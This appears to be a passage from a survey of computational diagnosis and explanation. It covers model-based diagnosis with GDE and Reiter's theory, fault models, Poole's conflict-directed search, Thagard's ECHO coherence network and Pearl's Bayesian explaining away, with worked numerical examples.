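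RED was a little more flexible. It could leave a reaction unexplained if it had already ruled out every antibody that might cause the reaction. But if even one plausible antibody remained, RED would use it to explain the reaction, without allowing for the possibility that the reaction was an error. Bylander and colleagues suggest that practical programs may have to accept explanations that leave some data out, because finding the best complete explanation can take too long. A different reason applies in the car example, where the most probable explanation may leave the smell unexplained even if computing time is unlimited.

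A finding can be left unexplained without being ignored. If one car in ten smells of fuel for an unrelated reason, the chip alone is the most probable explanation, but there is about a one-in-three chance that this car has a fuel leak, so a mechanic should check the fuel line.

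## Diagnosing circuits from failed predictions

All the programs so far relied on people who knew what each disorder does, but there may be no such people for a new machine. Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, points out that buyers of the latest car model would not agree to wait a year for repairs while mechanics gain experience of its faults. Rules drawn from experience can also depend on a particular design without mentioning it. For example, "If the lights work, the battery is not flat" is a good rule for most cars, but it can fail in a car with two batteries.

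Model-based diagnosis starts from a device's design, which describes how each part works and how the parts connect. The program uses this description to predict what the device should do. It searches for a fault only when an observation contradicts a prediction, much as inquiry in Peirce's account starts with a surprising fact. The failed prediction also narrows down where the fault could be.

Two papers in the same 1987 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* set out the method. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* gave general definitions and proofs in logic. De Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* described a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE). Both papers used the same small circuit as an example.

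### Three multipliers and two adders

The circuit has five inputs: A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Three multipliers feed two adders.

| Component | What it should do | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | multiply A by C | X = 6 |
| M2 | multiply B by D | Y = 6 |
| M3 | multiply C by E | Z = 6 |
| A1 | add X and Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | add Y and Z | G = 12 |

F and G are the outputs, and X, Y and Z are points inside the circuit. A technician measures F = 10 and G = 12.

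The prediction that F would be 12 depended on M1, M2 and A1 all working. Since F is 10, at least one of them is faulty. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations, so {M1, M2, A1} is the first one.

The other output matches its prediction, which may seem to clear M2, M3 and A2. But GDE can also reason backward from the wrong output:

1. If M1 works, X is 6.
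2. If A1 also works, Y must be 4, because F is 10.
3. If M3 works, Z is 6.
4. If A2 also works, G must be 4 + 6, or 10.

G is actually 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a second conflict set. The same measurement agrees with one prediction and contradicts another.

GDE does not treat a match between a prediction and a measurement as proof that the components involved are working, because a broken component can give the right output for some inputs, and two faults can cancel each other out.

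### From conflicts to diagnoses

In consistency-based diagnosis, as Reiter defines it, a diagnosis is a set of components for which the observations are consistent with the description of the device if those components are abnormal and all the others are normal. No smaller set drawn from the same components may also meet this condition.

He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if dropping any member would leave some conflict set without one. In the circuit, M1 and A1 each appear in both conflict sets, so either could be the only fault. M2 appears only in the first, so it needs a partner from the second. That gives four diagnoses:

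- M1 is faulty, and X is 4.
- A1 is faulty, and it adds 6 and 6 to get 10.
- M2 and M3 are faulty, and Y is 4 while Z is 8.
- M2 and A2 are faulty. Y is 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 to get 12.

De Kleer and Williams noted that GDE's method resembles covering, with minimal diagnoses in place of irredundant covers. A covering program needs a table of what each disorder can cause, whereas GDE works out the conflict sets from the circuit's design.

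The five components allow 32 combinations of working and faulty parts. After the two measurements, 27 are still possible, because other parts may also be broken without affecting the outputs. GDE keeps all 27 and represents them by the four minimal ones.

Finding a conflict set can take a lot of computation, so Reiter's procedure looks for new ones only when it needs them. If it finds {M1, M2, A1} first, it checks for each member in turn whether all the other components in the circuit could be working if that member were faulty. They could be if M1 or A1 were faulty, so each of these is a diagnosis by itself. The check on M2 fails and produces the second conflict set, from which the procedure branches again. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that the published version could miss some diagnoses, and they supplied a corrected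 one.

### Choosing the next measurement

Unlike Reiter's theory, GDE used probabilities to choose between diagnoses and decide what to measure next. Suppose each component independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. Before any measurement, there is a 95.1% chance that the whole circuit works. After the technician finds that F is 10, M1, M2 and A1 each have a 32.3% chance of being the only fault. After the technician finds that G is 12, M2 cannot be the only fault, and the chance rises to 47.8% each for M1 and A1. Each pair of faults is 1/99 as probable as either of these single faults.

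These figures use a shortcut that gives full credit to any combination of faults the measurement doesn't rule out. If A1 is broken, F could be any number, so the diagnosis does not predict 10 in particular. A more careful method would spread the probability evenly over all the values F could have. De Kleer and Williams reported that the shortcut rarely changed how many measurements GDE needed.

To choose a measurement, GDE uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

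> H = − (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the remaining combinations of faults. Entropy is high when many combinations are about equally probable and close to zero when one is almost certain. For each point the technician could measure, GDE calculates the average entropy that would remain after the measurement, and picks the point where this is lowest.

The best measurement is usually one with several possible results that are about equally likely. X is 4 if only M1 is faulty and 6 if only A1 is faulty, so measuring X should distinguish between the two diagnoses. Measuring Y or Z would not help much, because both would be 6 in either case.

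GDE expresses this as a score, where 1 means that a measurement would give no information and lower scores mean more information. If every remaining combination predicts a value, the score is 1 plus the sum of p log p over the possible results, with natural logarithms. Two equally likely results give 1 + 2 × (0.5 × log 0.5), or about 0.31. The exact figure for X is 0.28, because there is a small chance of other results.

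| Point to measure | Cost at the start | Cost after F = 10 | Cost after G = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.88 | – | – |
| G | 0.88 | 0.28 | – |
| X | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

At the start, every measurement has a cost close to 1, because the circuit is probably fine and any reading will probably be as expected.

The technician measures X and gets 6, which raises the probability that A1 is the only fault to 94.2%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate reaches about 90%, so a technician following this advice would now replace A1.

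That would be a mistake, because A1 is working correctly. In this example, de Kleer and Williams supposed that M2 gives a result 2 too low and A2 gives a result 2 too high, so the errors cancel at G. If the technician goes on to measure Y, the reading is 4, which means that M2 and at least one other component are faulty. Measuring Z then gives 6, and the probability that M2 and A2 are the faulty components rises to 97%.

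GDE could recover because it had given the right pair a probability of just under 1% rather than ruling it out. INTERNIST-1, by contrast, could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had made one. De Kleer and Williams call the fault in this example unusual, and they recommend a stricter threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. Still, the example shows that the program can give a wrong answer a high probability even when all its measurements are correct.

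GDE also needs far fewer numbers from experts than a medical program does. De Kleer and Williams cite a calculation that ten hypotheses and five yes-or-no tests can require 2,420 conditional probabilities. GDE needs one failure probability for each component and works out the rest from the design. This is possible because engineers understand how a circuit should work in much more detail than doctors understand how the body works.

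### A lamp that shines without power

The diagnosis "A1 is faulty" removes the reason to expect F to be 12 but gives no reason to expect 10. In Peirce's schema, a hypothesis must make the surprising fact a matter of course, and consistency-based diagnosis requires much less. Abductive diagnosis, as the term is used in this field, is closer to Peirce's schema because the diagnosis must entail the observations.

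David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compared the two approaches in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* with an example about batteries. In the example, a normal battery supplies between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, and two batteries in series supply 1.456 volts in total. If the first is normal, the second must supply less than 0.256 volts, so they cannot both be normal. Consistency-based diagnosis therefore gives two answers: the first battery is faulty, or the second is.

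An abductive program cannot reach either answer from the same knowledge, because "the battery is faulty" does not entail any particular voltage. It also needs a description of how batteries fail. Suppose a flat battery supplies between 0.3 and 1.2 volts and a shorted one supplies nothing. The program can then explain the reading by one shorted battery and one normal battery at 1.456 volts, or by two flat batteries. The consistency-based method leaves out the second explanation because it assumes that as many parts as possible are normal.

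Consistency-based diagnosis works better when a part fails in a way that nobody has seen before, because it needs no list of known faults. Its disadvantage is that it allows a "faulty" part to behave in any way, including ways that are physically impossible.

Lecture slides by Sebastian Iwanowski describe a circuit with a battery and three lamps. Lamps 1 and 2 are dark, and lamp 3 is lit. Most people would conclude that lamps 1 and 2 have burnt out. GDE finds this diagnosis but also another, in which the battery is dead and lamp 3 has a fault that makes it shine without power.

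The conflict sets show how this happens. The battery and lamp 1 cannot both be working, or lamp 1 would be lit, and the same is true of the battery and lamp 2. Lamps 1 and 3 cannot both be working either, because a working lamp 3 shines only if it has power, and that power would also light lamp 1. Lamps 2 and 3 conflict for the same reason. The two minimal hitting sets are therefore lamps 1 and 2, and the battery with lamp 3. The first diagnosis is sensible and the second is absurd, but they have the same prior probability if every part is equally likely to fail. Slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Knowledge Engineering* course describe a diagnosis like the second as "logically consistent but counter-intuitive".

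### Adding fault models

The usual reply was to give the program some knowledge of how parts fail. Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, extended GDE so that it could check whether a supposed fault would explain the observations. If a lamp can fail only by going dark, a fault in lamp 3 cannot explain the light, so the program can reject the absurd diagnosis.

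That works only if the list of faults is complete. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, de Kleer and Williams described a new program, Sherlock, which gave each component several modes, such as "good" or "output stuck at 1", and a probability for each. To keep GDE's ability to deal with unforeseen faults, they also gave each component an "unknown" mode that makes no predictions, so no observation can contradict it.

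Suppose a dead battery and a burnt-out lamp each have a probability of 1 in 100, and a lamp in an unknown mode has a probability of 1 in a million. The prior probability is then 1 in 10,000 for two burnt-out lamps and 1 in 100 million for a dead battery combined with a lamp in an unknown mode. The absurd second diagnosis is still possible, but the program gives it little weight unless later measurements rule out the first.

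Fault models can also change which measurement is best. De Kleer and Williams describe three inverters in a row, A, B and C, each of which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. Without fault models, all three are equally suspect. If A and B nearly always fail by getting stuck at 1, and C by getting stuck at 0, then A's usual fault would not explain the error, because A's output should be 1 anyway. The usual fault of either B or C would explain it, so the technician should measure the point between them.

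The extra knowledge makes the search harder. Five components have 32 combinations of modes if each has two modes, but 1,024 if each has four. Sherlock had to concentrate on the most probable combinations, and its builders tested it on circuits of up to 400 gates. *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models* (Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl, 1990) proposed describing what is physically impossible instead of how components fail. In the lamp example, the program would need only the rule that no lamp can shine without power.

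*A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (Console and Torasso, 1991) showed that consistency-based and abductive diagnosis are part of a range of possible definitions, and related the choice to how complete the model is. This seems right, because requiring a diagnosis to entail the observations is reasonable if the model includes nearly all the ways each part can fail, but may exclude the true diagnosis if it doesn't.

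### Conflicts in Bayesian networks

Poole later used conflicts to speed up probability calculations in Bayesian networks (*The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks*, Poole 2013, which first appeared in 1993). A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and their direct dependencies that encodes a joint probability distribution. A program could calculate any probability by going through every assignment of values to the variables, but the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of variables.

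Poole's program looks for the most probable assignments and stops early. This works best when nearly every variable has one value that is almost certain, as with a gate that works 99,999 times out of 100,000, because a few assignments then account for most of the probability. Let W be the total probability of the assignments found so far that agree with the observations, and let Q be the total probability of those still unexplored. The program's estimate of any posterior probability is then wrong by at most:

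> Q / ( 2 × (W + Q) )

To keep the error within one percentage point, Q can be at most about a fiftieth of W. If the observations are very improbable, W is tiny, so the program has to search much further.

He tested the program on a circuit that adds 100-bit numbers, with 500 gates and 1,300 variables. All the inputs were 0, so all the outputs should have been 0, but one of them was 1. The program had to find the five most probable assignments. It worked through the circuit from the first bit to the last, so it could spend a long time on faults in early gates that had nothing to do with the wrong output. Each of those faults would need a second fault further on to explain the error.

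Conflicts let the program avoid this. When it predicts a 0 and the observed value is a 1, Poole calls this a "failure of expectation". The program traces the prediction back to the variables it depended on. They cannot all have their normal values, so every assignment that fits the observations must include a fault among them. The program lowers its estimates for partial assignments that have not yet reached that fault, and it puts off those that already contain an irrelevant one. (The statistical conflict measure for Bayesian networks is a different idea with a similar name.)

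| Position of the wrong bit | Seconds without conflicts | Seconds with conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 25 | 56 | 13 |
| 50 | 188 | 10 |
| 75 | 408 | 7 |
| 100 | 718 | 4 |

Looking for conflicts made the program about 180 times as fast when the error was at the end, but slightly slower when the error was near the start, because there was little wasted work to avoid. When the program looked for conflicts, its running time grew only in proportion to the size of the circuit, and an adder with 39,000 variables took 275 seconds.

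Poole tested only this kind of circuit, and he noted that an existing exact method could also handle it efficiently by using the network's structure. He did not know how often other networks would have small conflicts that a program could find with little computation. The search also becomes very slow when the probabilities are less extreme, as they often are in medicine.

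## ECHO and the choice between rival scientific theories

An engineer can estimate how often a logic gate fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for scientific theories. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed the theory of explanatory coherence, a way of choosing between theories that needs no probabilities. He wrote a program, ECHO, to apply it. The user enters which hypotheses explain which observations and which statements contradict each other, and ECHO computes which statements to accept.

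Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised list of principles. In plain words:

- Coherence works in both directions. If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
- A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains. Hypotheses that explain something together also cohere with each other, but the more of them the explanation needs, the weaker each of these ties is.
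- Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
- Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
- Contradictory statements incohere.
- Two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they work together in an explanation.
- The acceptability of a statement depends on how well it coheres with all the others. It drops if the statement explains only a few of the relevant facts and many of the rest have no explanation.

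Thagard added the principle about competing hypotheses after 1989. It is a possible answer to Harman's question of how to tell which hypotheses compete. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could together have killed the dinosaurs, but scientists treat the two hypotheses as rivals, and so does ECHO. Thagard recognizes that the principle suits medicine less well, because a patient can have two diseases at once.

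### How the network works

ECHO represents each statement as a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. It accepts statements with positive activation and rejects those with negative activation. Positively weighted links connect statements that cohere, and negatively weighted links connect those that incohere. A special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, has a positive link to every observation. The other units start at 0, so activation spreads from the evidence unit to the observations and then to the hypotheses that explain them.

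In each cycle, ECHO multiplies the activation of each of a unit's neighbours by the weight of the link and adds up the results to get the unit's net input. It then updates every unit at once:

> new a = a × (1 − d) + net × (1 − a), if the net input is positive
>
> new a = a × (1 − d) + net × (a + 1), otherwise

Here a is the unit's activation and d is the decay, the share of its activation that the unit loses in each cycle. The factors (1 − a) and (a + 1) keep the activation between −1 and 1.

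Thagard chose weights of 0.04 for coherence and −0.06 for incoherence, with a decay of 0.05. He had run most of his main examples 1,000 times with different values and found that ECHO performed well as long as the positive weights were low relative to the negative ones. Otherwise, activation can circulate without settling. *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics* (Ranney and Thagard, 1988) used a weight of 0.055 for the links from the evidence unit to the observations.

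### A flat battery against a blown fuse

Suppose a car's radio, interior light and headlights are all dead. A flat battery would explain all three. A blown fuse would explain only the radio and the interior light, which share a fuse. The two hypotheses compete over two findings, and ECHO adds −0.06 to the weight of the link between them for each one, for a total of −0.12.

In the first cycle, each finding gets 0.055 from the evidence unit. In the second, the battery gets 3 × 0.04 × 0.055, or 0.0066, and the fuse gets 2 × 0.04 × 0.055, or 0.0044. In the third, the two hypotheses start to inhibit each other. The findings now have activations of about 0.104, so the battery's net input is 3 × 0.04 × 0.104 − 0.12 × 0.0044, or about 0.012. Its activation rises to 0.0066 × 0.95 + 0.012 × 0.9934, or about 0.018.

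| Cycle | Flat battery | Blown fuse | Radio and light (each) | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.075 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| 20 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| 30 | 0.487 | −0.002 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Settled | 0.71 | −0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Both hypotheses gain activation at first, but the battery gains it faster because of the headlights, and after about 16 cycles it inhibits the fuse strongly enough that the fuse's activation falls. The radio and the light end slightly below the headlights because the rejected fuse also lowers their activation.

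The result depends on how strongly the hypotheses inhibit each other. If the link between them had a weight of only −0.06, the battery hypothesis would settle at an activation of 0.54 and the fuse hypothesis at 0.27, and ECHO would accept both.

### Oxygen against phlogiston

Thagard's best-known simulation concerns a dispute in eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, but Antoine Lavoisier argued that the materials combine with oxygen from the air.

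The input consisted of eight observations, six hypotheses from each side, and the explanations that Lavoisier discussed. The oxygen and phlogiston theories both explained why burning gives off heat and light, and why heated metals turn into a powder called calx. Only the oxygen theory explained why a burned body gains exactly the weight of the air it absorbs, and why metals get heavier when they turn into calx. Only the phlogiston theory explained why one burning body can set fire to another. The oxygen hypotheses explained seven of the observations and the phlogiston hypotheses explained three. ECHO accepted the oxygen hypotheses and rejected the phlogiston hypotheses.

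ECHO did not directly penalize the oxygen theory for failing to explain the spread of fire. In INTERNIST-1, a disease lost points for each finding it left unexplained, but in ECHO a hypothesis only misses the support it would have gained by explaining the finding. But when no hypothesis explains a piece of evidence, ECHO raises the decay, which pulls every activation towards zero. This partly addresses the bad lot problem, because it reduces confidence in the best hypothesis but usually still ranks it first.

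### Observations that do not fit

A failed prediction counts directly against a hypothesis if someone has entered the contradiction into ECHO. Suppose the driver presses the horn and it sounds, which contradicts the hypothesis that the battery is flat. If this happens after the network has settled, and the decay stays at 0.05, the activation of the hypothesis drops only from 0.71 to 0.68. The contradiction has a larger effect on the report of the horn, which settles at 0.22, whereas an observation with no links to any hypothesis would settle at 0.52.

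If the driver enters all four findings at the start, the fuse wins, with an activation of 0.69 against −0.55 for the battery. The contradiction has a weight of −0.06, which cancels the support from one and a half of the battery's three explained findings, so the fuse takes the lead before the battery gains any activation. The facts and links are the same in both cases. A hypothesis that has already won can therefore survive an observation that would have defeated it if entered at the start, and none of Thagard's principles justifies this.

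Sometimes ECHO rejects an observation altogether. Ranney and Thagard modelled a student, "Pat", who was learning elementary physics. She seemed to remember that an object dropped by a walking man falls straight down, and the researchers entered this memory as evidence. Later she had to predict the path of an object thrown upward at an angle. She noticed that it moves horizontally at the top of its path, like the dropped object, yet she was sure that it would curve down. In the simulation, the activation of the false memory rose sharply at first, then fell below zero once the researchers added her beliefs about thrown objects, because the memory contradicted a hypothesis that explained those beliefs. Pat changed her mind in the same way.

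A second simulation concerned a surprising result. If the weight on a pendulum comes loose at the very end of its swing, it falls straight down, but nearly 90% of the paths that students predicted were not vertical. Ranney and Thagard combined several of these students into one, "Hal". His network contained both predictions and the hypotheses behind them, that the weight keeps moving sideways at the end of the swing or that it is momentarily at rest. It also contained a memory of children flying off playground swings.

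ECHO first accepted the sideways path. Observations of weights released elsewhere in the swing made little difference. Ranney and Thagard then linked "it falls straight down" to the evidence unit, and ECHO switched to the vertical path and to the hypothesis that the weight is at rest. The memory of the children also lost support. Very few of the real students had said they doubted that memory, so this part of the simulation was an untested prediction.

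In both simulations, the correct hypothesis was already in the network before ECHO ran. The surprise changed which hypothesis ECHO accepted but could not lead the program to a new one.

### How much depends on the encoding

ECHO relies on a person to say what explains what, and that person can unintentionally affect the result. If the driver listed the left and right headlights as separate findings, the battery explanation would gain extra support from one fact, much as INTERNIST-1 counted jaundice and dark urine separately. The oxygen simulation used Lavoisier's own case against phlogiston, and a supporter of phlogiston would probably have chosen different observations. So the simulation shows that Lavoisier's argument is coherent on his own terms, but not that chemists were right to accept it.

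Ranney and Thagard accept that there is "no foolproof algorithm" for turning what people say into propositions. They found it hard not to add obvious links that Pat had never mentioned. As a precaution, they built each network before adjusting any numerical settings. Thagard also used the same default settings for all his later examples, so he could not tune them to get the answer he wanted in each case.

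Schank and Ranney (1992), in *Assessing Explanatory Coherence*, tested the encoding more directly. Ten students explained aloud what would happen to the pendulum and rated how strongly they believed each of their own statements. The researchers removed the ratings and any comments that revealed them, then had up to four people turn each transcript into a network. They report that agreement between the coders was acceptable and that ECHO predicted the ratings well. These results ease the worry about careless or biased encoding, although the coders had worked out a shared guide beforehand. They don't address the problem of a one-sided source such as Lavoisier's argument, which careful coders would all encode in the same one-sided way.

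Language models could take over the encoding, and *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) tests them on building such networks.

### Activations and probabilities

The battery's final activation of 0.71 is not a probability, but Thagard suggests a rough way to convert activations into probabilities by adding 1 to each, dividing by 2, and rescaling the results for two contradictory hypotheses so that they sum to 1. If the battery and the fuse were the only possibilities and excluded each other, the battery's probability would be about 75%.

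But that figure doesn't reflect how surprising dead headlights would be with a blown fuse. If the headlights would also be dead in half of blown-fuse cases, they favour the battery by only 2 to 1. If they would be dead in one such case in a thousand, they favour it by 1,000 to 1. ECHO gives the same answer in both situations unless someone enters different strengths for the explanations. The conversion also fails in larger networks. In a simulation of Copernicus's case against Ptolemy, one Copernican hypothesis contradicts two Ptolemaic ones that don't contradict each other, so there is no single set of rivals to rescale.

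Thagard replies that scientists usually accept or reject a theory as a whole. ECHO's activations fit this, because a hypothesis that coheres with a rejected one tends to be rejected too. He also makes a more practical reply, that the probabilities are rarely available. He calculated that a Bayesian network built from ECHO's input for the Copernicus simulation, which has 143 propositions, would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's weights could supply only 469. Reproducing the way the simulation's hypotheses support and inhibit each other could require a single variable with 2⁸⁰ values.

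Some of that difficulty comes from insisting that the Bayesian network copy ECHO. Thagard reproduces competition between hypotheses by requiring an effect to be less probable when both causes are present than when only one is. That is wrong in the car example, where the radio is certainly dead if the battery is flat and the fuse has blown. Thagard acknowledges in a note that Bayesian networks can represent explaining away without this assumption, but adds that the calculation gets harder when two hypotheses compete over several findings. His complaint about missing numbers is stronger, because nobody knows the probability of a planetary observation given half of Ptolemy's hypotheses and not the other half.

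He also tried ECHO on a standard example from the Bayesian literature. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour, a practical joker, calls to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A burglary or an earthquake could have set it off, and the radio reports an earthquake. ECHO's result was that there had been an earthquake and no burglary. If Holmes knows that earthquakes rarely trigger the alarm, he can give that explanation a strength of 0.1 and the burglary 0.8. He can also enter the local burglary rate as a hypothesis that explains both the burglary and the crime statistics. With these additions, ECHO needs much the same numbers as a Bayesian network but isn't guaranteed to combine them correctly.

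Thagard sees little reason to use ECHO where the variables are few and the probabilities known. He expects it to work best in social and scientific reasoning, and expects probabilistic methods to work better in fault diagnosis and games of chance. Philosophers have raised a different challenge by proving that, under certain conditions, coherence cannot make a claim more probable. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) uses ECHO to examine how these proofs bear on explanatory coherence.

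### Comparing ECHO with people

Schank and Ranney, in *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence*, gave 48 people short texts about invented disputes. In one, Sue thinks a particle is a "zipton" and Amy thinks it is a "blinkon". At first each hypothesis explains two observations, one of which is explained by both, but physicists think that ziptons are common, which gives Sue's hypothesis some extra support. Readers then learned of another observation that only Amy's hypothesis explains. They rated each statement from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable).

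| Average rating | First text | After the new observation | After Amy's hypothesis also gets backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue's hypothesis | 3.58 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Amy's hypothesis | 3.48 | 4.12 | 4.29 |

ECHO made the same switch when given the new observation. The order in which people read about the two theories did not significantly affect their ratings.

Across all the statements, the rank correlation between ECHO's activations and people's ratings was 0.67. It rose to 0.78 after Schank and Ranney changed some settings and gave the backing statements, such as "physicists think ziptons are common", half the support of an observation. They made this second change because people believed those statements more than the hypotheses they backed, while ECHO gave the hypotheses higher activations. The increase therefore came partly from fitting the model to the ratings. Even 0.67 is weaker evidence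 than it seems, because people rated the observations at about 6.5 and the hypotheses between 3 and 5, so any model that ranks observations above hypotheses would get much of the order right. The switch from Sue to Amy is better evidence for ECHO than either correlation.

Other experiments support some of the principles separately. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, describe a study by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall about a woman who is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. People preferred the simpler explanation, that she is pregnant, to a combination of glandular fever, lack of exercise and a virus. But the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes research by Zemla and colleagues in which people rated more complex explanations higher, partly because these contained more detail.

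Khemlani and colleagues found that people prefer explanations that predict fewer unverified effects, a preference ECHO does not reproduce. In their experiments, one spell causes lumps and spots, another causes lumps, spots and bumps, and a patient has lumps but nobody knows whether he has the other symptoms. ECHO would give the spells equal support, because each explains the one observation. In problems of this kind, people found the spell with fewer possible effects more satisfying 72% of the time and the other spell 7% of the time. In another version, the spells were equally common and always caused their symptoms, so the known symptom did not favor either spell. People still chose the spell with fewer effects as the more likely cause 80% of the time.

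## Bayesian networks and the most probable explanation

The story of Mr Holmes and his burglar alarm, on which Thagard tried ECHO, goes back at least to 1983. Kim and Pearl used it in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* to show how two possible causes of one event affect each other's probability. A radio report of an earthquake "explains away" the alarm and makes a burglary less likely, even though an earthquake and a burglary could happen on the same day.

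Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated this kind of reasoning as a problem in probability. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and arrows run to it from its direct causes, which are called its parents. The arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete state of affairs, one multiplies together one entry from each table:

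> P(burglary, earthquake, alarm) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake)

A Bayesian network saves a lot of work in larger problems. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, the network's tables need at most 160 numbers.

### Explaining away

Kim and Pearl gave no figures for Holmes, so suppose that on any day the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000 and of an earthquake 2 in 1,000. The alarm rings 90% of the time when there is only a burglary, 30% when there is only an earthquake and 93% when there are both. It rings with neither on one day in 10,000.

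| What happened | Prior probability | Chance of alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary only | 0.000998 | 0.9 | 0.000898 |
| Earthquake only | 0.001998 | 0.3 | 0.000599 |
| Both | 0.000002 | 0.93 | 0.000002 |
| Neither | 0.997002 | 0.0001 | 0.000100 |

The products add up to about 0.0016, and the two rows with a burglary make up 56% of that, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to 56%. The radio report leaves only the two rows with an earthquake, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.3%. That is still three times the original figure, because a burglary and an earthquake together are about three times as likely to set off the alarm as an earthquake alone.

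Harman had asked how to tell which hypotheses compete. INTERNIST-1 and ECHO each needed a special rule for this, but in a Bayesian network the competition follows from the probabilities. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until Holmes learns about the alarm, so hearing the radio report of an earthquake before then would not have changed his estimate of the probability of a burglary.

### Degrees of belief and commitments

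In *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, Pearl (1987) distinguished two things a program can do with such a network. In belief updating, it calculates the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence, such as the 56% for a burglary. In belief revision, it assigns every unobserved variable a value so that the values are jointly the most probable given the evidence, and this set of values is called the most probable explanation.

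Pearl thought that everyday beliefs are mostly commitments. In his example, John wants cereal and walks to the cupboard without working out the odds that there is any left. Surprised to find the cupboard empty, he replaces his firm belief that there is cereal with another firm belief, that Mary must have finished it at breakfast.

The most probable explanation may not consist of the most probable value of each variable. Pearl's example is a circuit whose output is on only if all three inputs are on. A technician finds that the output is off and the second input is on, so at least one of the other two inputs must be off. Before the test, the first input had a 45% chance of being off and the third had a 40% chance.

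| Explanation | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first input is off | 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 | 40.3% |
| Only the third input is off | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | 32.8% |
| Both are off | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 26.9% |

Adding up the rows gives a 67.2% chance that the first input is off and a 59.7% chance that the third is. A technician who took the likelier state of each input would conclude that both are off, which is the least probable of the three explanations. The most probable explanation has the third input on, although the chance of that is only 40.3%. This happens because of explaining away, since either failure accounts for the dead output. Learning that the third input was off would make the chance that the first was off too drop back to 45%.

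Accepting every statement whose probability passes some threshold causes a similar problem, known as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts that each ticket will lose must believe that no ticket will win, even though one must. Pearl's rule avoids this contradiction because it selects a single consistent state of affairs. But if one person holds two tickets and everyone else holds one, the rule selects as the winner the person with two, whose chance of winning is only 0.2%.

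Pearl recognized this drawback. He thought the rule was justified on practical grounds if the best explanation is much more probable than the second best, or if someone has to choose one answer and all mistakes are equally bad, as in a multiple-choice exam. He also recommended reporting the probabilities of both the best and second-best explanations. The rule has the bad lot problem too, since it can only choose among the possibilities in the network.

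### Passing messages

Pearl's method avoids checking every combination of values by giving each variable its own small processor, which exchanges messages only with the variable's parents and children. These messages carry the support from causes (the parents) and effects (the children), and the processor multiplies them to get the result for its variable.

For belief updating in the circuit, the first input's result comes from these steps:

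1. Its prior probabilities are 0.45 for off and 0.55 for on.
2. If it is off, the output will be off whatever the third input does, so the message from the gates has a value of 1 for "off". If it is on, the third input must be off, so the value for "on" is 0.4.
3. Multiplying gives 0.45 for off and 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 for on. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 67.2% and 32.8%.

The value of 1 in the second step is the sum over both states of the third input, 0.6 + 0.4. In belief revision, the processors take the larger term instead of the sum, so the message for "off" becomes 0.6 and the message for "on" stays at 0.4. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.27 for off and 0.22 for on, so the first processor chooses "off". The third input's processor gets 0.22 for off and 0.27 for on, and chooses "on". Together these choices form the most probable explanation, although neither processor had information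 about the whole circuit. If two explanations tie, the processors also need to record which values belong together, or they might mix parts of both.

This works if there is only one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the time the messages take to settle grows with the length of the network's longest path.

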